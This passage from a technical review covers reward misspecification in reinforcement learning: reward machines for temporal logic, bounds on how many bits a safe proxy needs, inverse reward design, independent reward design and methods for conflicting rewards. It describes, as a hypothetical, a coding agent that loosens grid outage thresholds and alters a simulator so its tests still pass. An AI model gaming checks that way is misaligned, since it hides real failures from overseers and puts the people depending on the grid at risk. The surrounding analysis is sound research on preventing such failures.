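The alternative is to score a policy by its long-run average reward per step. A machine that gives a reward of 0 until the robot arrives and 1 per step afterwards produces an average equal to the probability of arrival, so it translates "eventually reach the goal" exactly. A similar machine handles "always stay safe". But Alur and colleagues show that a machine that reads only labels can't handle "return to the charging dock infinitely often". A robot may satisfy this by returning at very long intervals, which makes its average reward close to that of a robot that never returns.

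They left open whether a machine that reads states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can, for every LTL formula. The machine records every transition the agent has encountered. When the record contains a loop that would satisfy the formula if repeated forever, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps to that loop.

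The record makes the machine exponentially large. With ten environment states, four actions and a formula that needs three states of memory, there are up to 1,200 possible transitions and so up to 2¹²⁰⁰ possible records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, the machine can be about as small as the formula's automaton. The proof also assumes finitely many, fully observable states. It guarantees that the agent finds the best policy in the limit but does not bound how long that takes, and earlier results rule out such a bound for LTL in general.

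*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) changes the logic instead, by adding discount factors to its temporal operators. If every temporal operator in a formula has the same discount factor, a reward machine with ordinary discounted rewards reproduces the formula's value exactly. These rewards suit standard algorithms, but the designer has to accept discounting as part of the task's meaning.

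### How much a designer would have to say

The designer in the porch example knows both sites and still fails. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate. They ask how much information about her wishes the proxy reward must contain to be safe there, and measure it in bits as the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. Any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy, whether code or a set of human judgements, must be at least that many bits long.

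Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could patch this flaw once she had seen it, but they argue that there are too many possible flaws to exclude in advance.

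They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value V₀ is the expected true reward of the best policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot with such a policy falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value V̄ is what a fully capable agent achieves by optimising the best reward function chosen with no information, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that result. Performance is catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

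The theorem also needs a measure of how reachable outcomes are. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. A proxy that avoids catastrophe must then satisfy

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The theorem has these conditions:

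- The reward depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and are unrelated to what is attainable.
- The proxy depends on the true reward but contains no further information about the environment.
- The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy that exactly maximises the proxy.

The factor 1/p comes from the designer's ignorance of the environment. In a simplified version of the proof with p = 1/1,000, outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group is attainable in the agent's environment. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy's top-ranked outcome has to be good in most of them. Specifying what is good in one group gives no information about the others,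 so the total she needs is 1,000 times D.

With V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is large for a handwritten rule but small for a dataset. Marklund and colleagues reach far higher totals for the coding agent by assuming that each outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer must list millions or billions of outcomes. But in their own analysis, D depends on the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far smaller. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough, however long a full description would be.

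The designer needs a long message mainly because rewards are assumed to be independent across outcomes. If the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, no short rule can describe what she wants. Real preferences, however, have patterns, so an owner who dislikes tyre marks on the lawn on Monday also dislikes them on Tuesday.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known classes. All outcomes in a class are equally good, and different classes are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable class. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they examine, either every outcome in a class is attainable in a given environment or none is, so p stays the same.

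That extreme case is doubtful for a broad class. "The parcel is on the step and nothing is damaged" covers an enormous number of outcomes, which differ in the position of the parcel and the shape of the clouds, and a capable robot needs to attain only one of them. If a class contains a billion outcomes, and each is attainable with probability one in a billion independently of the rest, the robot can attain at least one 63% of the time. With D unchanged, the bound falls from 2.3 billion bits to about 4. Attainability within a real class probably lies between these extremes.

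The harder question is how broad a class of equally good outcomes can be. The class "the parcel is on the step" includes deliveries in which the robot knocked someone over on the way, and each exception the designer states makes the class narrower. She can easily meet the theorem's requirements if a few broad concepts capture nearly everything she cares about, but they may be too demanding if her wishes are full of unrelated exceptions. The theorem doesn't establish which is true, so Marklund and colleagues go too far when they write that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development.

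A designer may be able to get around the bound by relaxing the other conditions. The theorem doesn't cover a reward for imitating human actions, just as Abel and colleagues' proof didn't cover a reward for pressing the right button, but an imitation reward can't specify anything that people don't know how to do. A designer who knows the deployment range can concentrate on outcomes that are attainable there, which raises p. She can also keep correcting the proxy while the agent operates, so she doesn't have to specify everything in advance.

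The last condition, an agent that exactly maximises the proxy, is the subject of a further theorem. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − D(its policy ‖ the uninformed policies)

where D now measures the distance between two distributions over policies, and a small λ keeps the agent close to the harmless baseline. They prove that, however few bits the designer provides, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better result than V₀, provided that the best uninformed policies aren't always equally good. Their proof uses a proxy made of the true reward plus random noise, and shows that the first slight increase in λ helps on average. A handwritten proxy tends to be wrong in a consistent direction, like the one that left out lava, and the proof doesn't cover errors of that kind or show how large λ can safely become.

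## Inferring a common objective from rewards written one environment at a time

Suppose the parcel robot's designer is thinking only of the campus. She wants the robot to take the long route there, so she writes w = 1.5, and it does. Any w above 0.5 gives that route, so her choice is poor evidence of how far above 0.5 the true w lies. It gives no evidence about flower beds, because the campus has none.

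Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced along with the lava example, builds this reasoning into the robot. The robot treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward and assigns each candidate reward a probability based on what the proxy makes the robot do in the environment the designer wrote it for. In a new environment, the robot can then be confident about the reward for grass and cautious about anything the designer never had to consider.

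### From a proxy to a probability

The method needs a model of how designers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the environment she has in mind:

P(proxy | w, E) = exp(β × R_w(proxy's route in E)) / Z(w)

Here R_w is the return if w is the true weight, and β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 she writes proxies at random, and higher values make serious mistakes rarer. With routes scored in minutes and β = 1, a proxy whose route is one minute worse is about 2.7 times less likely.

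The normalising constant Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies she could have written add up to 1:

Z(w) = Σ exp(β × R_w(route in E)), summed over all possible proxies

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after seeing the proxy:

P(w | proxy, E) ∝ P(proxy | w, E) × P(w)

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that 0.25, 0.75 and 1.5 are the only possible values, both for the true w and for the proxy. All three are equally likely beforehand, β is 1, and the robot always takes the best route under its proxy. On the campus, the short route costs 4 + 10w and the long one costs 9. A proxy of 0.25 produces the short route and the other two produce the long one, so

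P(1.5 | w, campus) = e⁻⁹ / (e^−(4 + 10w) + 2e⁻⁹)

This is 0.07 if the true w is 0.25, 0.48 if it is 0.75 and 0.50 if it is 1.5. The robot assigns almost equal probability to 0.75 and 1.5, even though the designer wrote 1.5, and about 7% to 0.25.

All of this information comes from Z, because the long route crosses no grass and the numerator is therefore e⁻⁹ for every w. In the park, the numerator alone would be misleading. The short route there has a reward of −(6 + 20w), so a designer who chose it would seem to favour w = 0.25 over w = 0.75 by a factor of about 22,000, only because a low w reduces the penalty for any route over grass. Dividing by Z corrects for this by comparing the route with those the other proxies would have produced.

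Z also makes the method slow to compute, because its sum has a term for every proxy the designer could have written, and each term requires the robot to plan a route. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, that is ten billion planning problems. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable, because the likelihood contains a normalizing constant that is as hard to compute as the posterior's own.

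Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In one, they sample some proxies, plan a route for each and sum over only those routes. They found that adding the route produced by the candidate w helped, presumably because the comparison then always includes a good route.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible routes, raised to the power β. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do in the design environment, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. On the campus, which has only two routes, this gives 0.25 a probability of about 4% instead of 7%.

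### Planning with an uncertain reward

Suppose a new site has a surface that the campus lacked. The short route crosses it and takes 5 minutes, while the long route avoids it and takes 8. Any weight on this surface would have produced the same behaviour on the campus, so the robot can't infer the weight from the proxy and has only its prior. Say that under this prior, crossing is equally likely to do damage worth 10 minutes or to bring a benefit of the same size.

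The two cancel on average, so a robot that minimises expected cost counts the short route as 5 minutes and drives across. For any reward that is linear in its weights, maximising the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so the uncertainty doesn't change the plan. Dylan Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that in practice this differs little from following the literal proxy.

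Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot samples several possible weights from the posterior, scores each route by its worst return under any of them, and takes the route with the best score. In the example, the short route could count as 15 minutes and the long one counts as 8 either way, so the robot takes the long one.

They also tried taking the worst case separately at each step, which is more cautious because different steps can use different weights. This avoided lava much more reliably. They suggest this is probably because scoring whole routes works only if a single sampled set of weights includes a bad value for every kind of terrain, whereas the stepwise version needs only one bad value for each kind somewhere among the samples. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) gives a softer alternative, which scores each state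 by its average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely, he told AXRP, and it took him a long time to find out why. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which route it favours, so the inference can't determine the constant and leaves it at an arbitrary value. But the constant does affect the worst case. In the example, add 25 minutes to both routes under the hypothesis that crossing is beneficial:

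| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing is harmful | 15 | 8 |
| Crossing is beneficial | −5 + 25 = 20 | 8 + 25 = 33 |
| Worst case | 20 | 33 |

Each hypothesis still favours the same route as before, but the robot now drives across.

The remedy is to choose a reference point to which all the sampled reward functions must give the same value. If the reference is the starting state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If it is the average trip in the design environment, the robot favors trips like those it would have taken there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried measuring each route against all the others available. The average trip worked best in their tests. They attribute this to how closely the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. The designer has to choose the reference point because the posterior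 does not determine it. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that for a system to act differently when it is uncertain, "you have to say what to do in that case".

### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target quickly, prefer dirt to grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps had the same mix with 5% lava added, and the score was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They compared inverse reward design with a robot that followed the proxy literally, under four conditions:

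- **Side effect.** The robot has a feature for lava, but the training maps never show what its weight should be.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot has two terrain sensors that always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations.** The robot has no feature for lava, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depends on the terrain. The proxy is a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
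- **Classifier.** A program first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy scores the label.

Inverse reward design with risk-averse planning avoided lava reliably in the first two conditions and almost as well with raw observations. In the reward-hacking condition, reward functions that rely on either sensor explain the training behaviour equally well, so the robot prefers a target on which both sensors agree. The result with raw observations is more impressive because neither the designer nor the robot has any concept of lava. Many linear reward functions fit the three familiar terrains, and some of them give lava a very low score. The robot avoids lava because it plans for the worst case among these functions.

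The classifier condition was much harder for every method. A classifier with only three labels must assign one of them to lava, and if it assigns "target", the robot is rewarded for driving there. Inverse reward design also did worse because it had to infer both a linear reward that matched the behaviour and the uncertainty around that reward from observations the classifier had transformed. This is discouraging for real robots, many of which use classifiers to interpret camera images.

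The experimenters drew the proxies at random in the first two conditions and used preset scores in the others, rather than having a person write them. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2017) published, one reviewer called the tests "simple toy MDPs" and wanted to see a real problem with a reward from a human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the method. It can find the true reward only if the candidates include it or a close approximation, and a linear function of a cell's colour values probably can't represent "avoid lava". The error model treats a designer's mistakes as random, although real designers may make consistent errors in one direction. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unexpected things that would be good, such as a pot of gold.

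Later methods also assume that a written reward may be wrong, but they ask people for more input. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021), the robot shows the designer environments where her current reward is likely to fail. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), asks people to compare the behaviour produced by a proxy reward with the behaviour of a reference policy, then changes the proxy only where it gave too high a reward.

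### One proxy for each environment

If a robot can interpret one proxy in the light of where the designer wrote it, it can do the same with several. Ratner and colleagues rely on this in independent reward design, where the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment and needs to get the right behaviour only there. The robot then multiplies the likelihoods:

P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy₁ | w, E₁) × P(proxy₂ | w, E₂) × …

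Multiplying them assumes that, given the true reward, what she wrote for one environment has no influence on what she writes for the next.

Suppose the designer writes 1.5 for the campus, as before, and 0.25 for the park. In the park, 0.25 and 0.75 both produce the short route, which costs 6 + 20w, and 1.5 produces the long one, which costs 26. The likelihood of the park proxy is therefore

P(0.25 | w, park) = e^−(6 + 20w) / (2e^−(6 + 20w) + e⁻²⁶)

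| True w | Likelihood of 1.5 on the campus | Likelihood of 0.25 in the park | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.500 | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.480 | 0.498 | 0.239 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | almost 0 |

The most probable weight is 0.75. The designer never wrote that value, but it is the only candidate under which neither of her choices was a mistake.

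The other two candidates get different probabilities because they imply mistakes of different sizes. If the true w were 0.25, her campus proxy would have made each trip there 2.5 minutes worse, a believable mistake. If it were 1.5, her park proxy would have made each trip there 10 minutes worse. β determines how much such mistakes count against a candidate. At β = 0.1, the robot treats the designer as so unreliable that neither 0.25 nor 0.75 gets a probability above 38%.

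The size of the numbers she wrote matters only through the routes they produce. If the highest proxy available to her had been 15 instead of 1.5, and she had written that for the campus, every figure in the table would stay the same, because 15 produces the same routes as 1.5 at both sites. Averaging her two proxies would be far less stable. The average of 1.5 and 0.25 is 0.875, which happens to work at both sites, but the average of 15 and 0.25 is about 7.6, which sends the robot on the 26-minute trip around the park.

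Ratner and colleagues plan with the posterior mean, here about 0.69, which gives the right route at both sites. But using only the mean discards the uncertainty that risk-averse planning relies on, so their robot would drive over an unfamiliar surface whose average weight is zero. They accept this because they aim to make rewards easier to write, and they note that a risk-averse planner could use the same posterior.

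In this example the proxies differ but the routes are compatible. Adding a proxy for the garden would make them contradictory.

### Tests with people

Ratner and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework. Each participant designed rewards both jointly and independently, using sliders to set the weights.

In the first study, 30 people worked on five grid worlds with different mixes of terrain. The experimenters hid the true reward and showed participants the path it produced, which participants had to reproduce. The experimenters then measured regret on 100 new, randomly generated maps. Independent design was faster and led to lower regret. On the experimenters' scale for ease and speed, independent design had a mean rating of 5.49, against 2.35 for joint design. All participants did the independent task first, so any practice effect would have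 favored joint design.

The second study had 60 participants and a simulated seven-joint robot arm, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The weights applied to the distances from the end of the arm to the person's head and torso, the vase and the table. The results were in the same direction as the first study's, this time with the order of the tasks balanced. Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret.

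Independent design could have helped in two ways, by splitting up the problem and by treating the proxies as evidence about the common objective. To separate these effects, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards, as if the designer had written the same proxy in every environment. This reduced the regret of joint design in the grid worlds, but independent design still did better, so splitting up the problem also helped.

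They then varied the grid worlds to find out when the method helps, with 80 participants in each of three further experiments.

**Features per environment.** Independent design did better than joint design when each map showed three or four of the five kinds of terrain. The two methods did about equally well when each map showed two kinds or all five. Trade-offs between two kinds are easy with either method, while a map with all five forces the designer to set every weight at once, which independent design is meant to avoid. The pattern was clearest in the participants' ratings and weaker for time and regret.

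Independent design consistently led to lower regret and better ratings with three, five, seven or nine maps, but the time saving was significant only with five. Three maps are few enough to handle together, and seven or nine separate tasks take a while even if each is easy.

**Size of the feasible sets.** People finished a map faster when its feasible set was large, meaning that many reward functions produced the right path there. But such maps reveal less about the true reward, and regret was lower overall when the feasible sets were small. Independent design reduced regret significantly where the sets were large, but only slightly where they were small.

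Across the sensitivity experiments, independent design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. These figures are probably a better guide to what a designer can expect than those from the main studies, because the original grid worlds had five maps, each with only some of the features, and these conditions turned out to suit the method best. Liampas adds a little support from other grid worlds, where choosing the best of several reward functions separately for each environment gave more accurate results than choosing one for all of them.

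The studies' main limitation is that participants could see the path they were supposed to produce. Ratner and colleagues showed it to them so that everyone would work towards the same goal, but a real designer has to decide what she wants the robot to do. In the parcel robot's park, that means deciding whether 20 metres of grass are worth 20 minutes, and splitting the problem may not make that decision any easier. It may even make her decisions less consistent, since she can no longer see the other sites. The studies can't show whether it does, because a single hidden reward produced all the paths, which guaranteed that they were consistent.

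### Treating new objects as familiar ones

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava, but it also avoids a brick path if it has only seen concrete. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, in which the robot treats a new object like a familiar one that serves the same purpose.

Their example is a person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. A reward learned from this may give paintbrushes a high value and modelling clay an arbitrary one. GIFT, which stands for "Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards", deals with the clay in three steps:

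1. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with default movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. It writes a description of what the person seems to want, such as "pack art supplies".
2. Using this description, the model matches each object in a new scene to an object from training, or labels it a distractor if it is irrelevant. The clay becomes a paintbrush, and a dish scrubber becomes a distractor.
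3. The robot scores its possible movements in this translated scene with the reward function it already has, without retraining.

The description matters because objects can belong together for one purpose but not for another. If the person wanted to set aside painting supplies, an easel would belong with the paintbrush but the clay would not.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with a robot arm: carrying a mug without passing near things that water would damage, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack, and putting things in a drawer. The last two tasks each had two versions with different intents, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. The tasks used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. They scored the reward by how often it ranked the preferred trajectory above the other in a pair, counting ties as half.

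GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by about 7% on the mug and spill tasks. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by prompting the same language model without stating the intent. The first two tended to wrongly match a toothbrush with a paintbrush and a paper ring with a diamond one. Even when Amin and colleagues tuned the thresholds of these two methods on the test answers, the tuning only replaced one kind of error with another.

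A hidden reward function generated the preferences in the simulations, so these scores don't show how well GIFT captures what real people want. The physical tests used demonstrations on a Franka arm, but covered only two of the tasks and a few objects. GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone in these tests, as intended.

Amin and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that the translation introduces. If K is the similarity between the new state and the familiar one, from 0 to 1, the error in the return is at most

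L × Σ(1 − K), summed over the steps

where L limits how fast the reward can change as similarity falls. This offers less protection than it appears to. In their implementation K is either 0 or 1 and comes from the language model's own judgement. When K is 1 the bound is zero, but only because the proof assumes that objects with K = 1 have the same reward. If the model wrongly matches lava to a dirt path, that assumption is false and the bound doesn't apply.

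Labeling an object a distractor carries a similar risk, because an object can be irrelevant to what the person demonstrated and still be dangerous. If all the demonstrations were about keeping off the flowers, the robot might treat lava as irrelevant and ignore it. Inverse reward design would handle lava better than GIFT would, though it would handle the brick path worse.

A robot could in principle use GIFT's match when confidence is high and plan for the worst case otherwise, but GIFT has no calibrated measure of confidence and can't decline to answer. It queries the language model ten times and keeps the most common answer, but doesn't treat disagreement among the ten as a sign of uncertainty. Amin and colleagues suggest that a later version could estimate its uncertainty and ask the user more questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expected their posterior to be most useful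 for deciding what to ask the designer next.

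## What to do when the separately written rewards disagree

The parcel robot's designer now turns to the garden. She wants the long route there, and of the three possible proxies only 1.5 produces it, so she writes 1.5. The short route costs 5 + 5w and the long one costs 12, so the likelihood of her choice is

P(1.5 | w, garden) = e⁻¹² / (2e^−(5 + 5w) + e⁻¹²)

The robot multiplies this by the product it already had from the campus and the park.

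| True w | Campus and park | Garden | Product | Posterior before | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.0016 | 0.00006 | 0.13 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | 0.239 | 0.019 | 0.0046 | 0.87 | 0.986 |
| 1.5 | 0.00002 | 0.45 | 0.00001 | almost 0 | 0.002 |

The probability that w = 0.75 rises from about 87% to about 98.6%. But at that weight the short route counts as only 8.75 minutes, so the robot drives over the flower beds, which the designer wrote the garden proxy to prevent.

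This happens because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. If the true w were 0.25, her garden proxy would have made each trip there 5.75 minutes worse. If it were 0.75, the loss would be 3.25 minutes. Both mistakes would be serious, but the second is smaller and so about 12 times more probable at β = 1. The park had already nearly ruled out 1.5, the only candidate under which the garden proxy makes sense. Normalising then scales the three tiny products up to add to 1, which hides how small they were. The robot could have detected the conflict, because after the campus and the park its own model gave her only a 1.7% chance of writing 1.5 for the garden.

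Risk-averse planning doesn't help much, because it samples from the same posterior. Fifty samples would include 1.5 only about one time in ten.

### Why the proxies might disagree

The designer may have made a mistake. Perhaps she misread the map and would accept the short route if she looked again. In that case 0.75 is a good answer, and the robot only needs her to confirm it.

Alternatively, the robot may lack a feature, such as the separate one for flower beds. In that case, more proxy rewards of the same kind will only narrow its estimate around a wrong weight for grass.

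Or the wishes may really differ, because the garden's owner is fussier about ordinary turf. The reward then has to depend on the owner.

All three explanations produce the same three numbers, so the robot needs other evidence because more computation can't tell them apart. A slip should disappear when the designer reviews the route. A preference about beds should appear wherever there are beds, and an owner's preference should still appear when that owner has a different garden.

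The robot's model of the designer may also be wrong. For example, she might have exaggerated to make her point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Milli and Dragan, who found that a learner does worse if it assumes a person is teaching when she is speaking literally than if it makes the opposite mistake. The survey also cites Freedman and co-workers, who studied wrong assumptions about which options the person was choosing from and found that the harm ranged from large to none. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

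### Mixing behaviours instead of weights

In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) propose that an agent with two conflicting reward functions should fall back on a broader distribution over rewards when it can't yet find out which one is wrong. In their example, an assistant books a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, which suggests weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

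The $9 flight scores highest under the first pair of weights, and the $1 flight scores highest under the second. Averaging the two pairs gives weights of −5 and −5, and the four flights then score −50, −35, −40 and −50. The assistant therefore books the $2, 5-hour flight, which isn't the top choice under either original pair.

Averaging the rewards is a reasonable bet here. The $2 flight scores −47 under the first weights and −23 under the second, while a coin toss between the best flight under each set of weights averages −50 under both. But averaging leaves the assistant with a single reward function and no doubt about it, so it has no reason to ask Alice. Averaging can also lose something the rewards agree on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues construct a case with three possible end states, in which each reward alone leads to a state with a certain feature, but their average leads to the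 one state without it.

They list four properties that a combined distribution should have:

1. It includes every reward function made by taking each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case the sources are wrong about different features.
2. It includes rewards that make all the intermediate trade-offs, such as those that would pick the middle two flights.
3. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, so do the rewards in the distribution. In the strong version this holds feature by feature.
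4. The two sources' behaviours come up about equally often, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes what the two rewards make an agent do. To draw one reward from the distribution, it

1. picks a random share b between 0 and 1;
2. simulates a set of trajectories, each from an agent that optimises the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise;
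3. uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward under which an agent would reproduce the average feature totals of the whole set.

Repeating this many times gives the distribution. Every reward in it leads to average feature totals of

α × (totals under the first reward) + (1 − α) × (totals under the second)

for some α between 0 and 1. An agent that follows any of these rewards therefore does no worse, on average, than it would by following the worse of the two originals. That is a modest guarantee if both originals are bad. The proof also assumes a true reward that is linear in the features, and an agent that chooses with the same degree of randomness as the simulated ones.

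The guarantee covers only the environment in which the simulation ran, and the inferred rewards can be very odd elsewhere. The flights show why, although Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't work through this case. Dollars plus hours come to 10 per trip in a set that mixes the $1 and $9 flights, but to 7 and 8 for the two middle flights. A linear reward can make an agent choose both outer flights and avoid the middle ones only if it rewards spending money and travelling for longer. An agent that took this reward to a new list of flights would look for slow, expensive ones.

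A variant, MIRD-IF (for "independent features"), simulates agents with every mixed-and-matched set of weights from the first property, instead of just the two original sets. It covers more possibilities, but the number of sets doubles with each feature on which the sources differ, so 20 such features give over a million. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the two methods with five baselines that work on the weights directly.

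| Method | Keeps agreed behaviour | Mixed-and-matched weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | partly | no | no | no |
| Normal distribution around the average | no | yes | yes | no |
| All averages of the two originals | partly | no | no | roughly |
| All averages of the mixed-and-matched weights | weakly | yes | yes | roughly |
| Mixed-and-matched weights, equally likely | weakly | yes | no | yes |
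| MIRD | fully | no | no | yes |
| MIRD-IF | weakly | yes | yes | yes |

No method has all four properties, and a test in a toy kitchen suggests why. Flour can become pasta, or it can become dough and then cake or toast, and no step can be reversed. One reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The agent avoids actions that would stop it from earning a reward that may later turn out to be the right one. With MIRD it made dough, because neither original reward would lead it to make pasta. With MIRD-IF it kept the flour, because MIRD-IF can combine the zero for cake from one reward with the zero for toast from the other, which leaves a reward for pasta alone. Making dough is the right choice if at least one of the original rewards is right about what to cook, but keeping the flour is right if one overrates cake and the other overrates toast.

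In another test, one reward gave 1 for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. The best plan was to make dough and then stop. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the larger reward determined the agent's behavior less often than with the other methods, but the agent sometimes did nothing because the inference step had given dough a negative reward. The tests used five random seeds and one small grid. Each sample from MIRD's distribution also requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which would be very slow for a real robot.

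### Noticing that no candidate fits

MIRD assumes that the sources conflict. A robot can also check whether any of its candidate rewards explains what a person did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by inferring β, the person's reliability, along with the reward weights. If the robot has the right features, some set of weights will make the person look competent; otherwise, she looks erratic under all of them and the inferred β is low.

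This would help in the garden. Suppose the parcel robot initially gives equal probability to β = 1 and β = 0, where β = 0 means the designer picks proxies at random. After the campus and the park, the probability of β = 1 is 45%. After the garden, it drops to 4%, and the probability of w = 0.75 falls from 58% to 36% instead of rising.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 weightings of three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low under every weighting.

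The method also made both kinds of error. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop mattered. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the formula rewarded lowering it at once, so a single demonstration looked erratic even though the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. They also expect missing features to be harder to detect with a richer set of candidate features, because one of the candidates will usually fit.

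In a second study, people pushed the robot's arm to correct it, and the robot ignored pushes that it couldn't explain. This significantly reduced regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature and made no significant difference when the robot had it. But ignoring a push only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, and the person still doesn't get what she wanted.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) uses hard limits instead of probabilities. Each correction rules out the weights incompatible with it, and if none are left, the algorithm reports that its candidates were inadequate. This is the same feasible-set calculation as before, and it would detect the conflict over the garden immediately. However, one careless correction can permanently rule out the right weights.

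### Finding out what is missing

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask a person to teach it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) proposes that the person guide the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from the middle of a flower bed out to the path. The robot assumes that the feature never increases along the way, so a path through ten states gives it 45 comparisons between pairs of states. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends this to teaching a whole reward one feature at a time. Non-experts taught useful features in simulation, but the advantage over learning the reward directly was less clear when those features were noisy. The person also has to know which feature is missing, and some features are harder to demonstrate than distance from an object.

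Sometimes a feature is on the robot's list but people didn't attend to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary widely across demonstrations. Wide variation can mean the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, these new demonstrations raised the true reward by 2.1% of its range. Demonstrations given without an explanation lowered it by 1.8%, and those given after watching the robot lowered it by 1.6%. The experimenters made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study tests whether the explanation helps, not whether the robot can detect the right feature.

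*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts afresh on poorly taught ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. With few questions, this did up to 30.8% better in simulation than the standard method. But a language model helps identify the irrelevant features, and if it wrongly labels one irrelevant, the robot will hardly ask about it. Neither method can learn that flower beds matter unless "metres of bed" is already on the list of features.

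### Caution, questions or separate objectives

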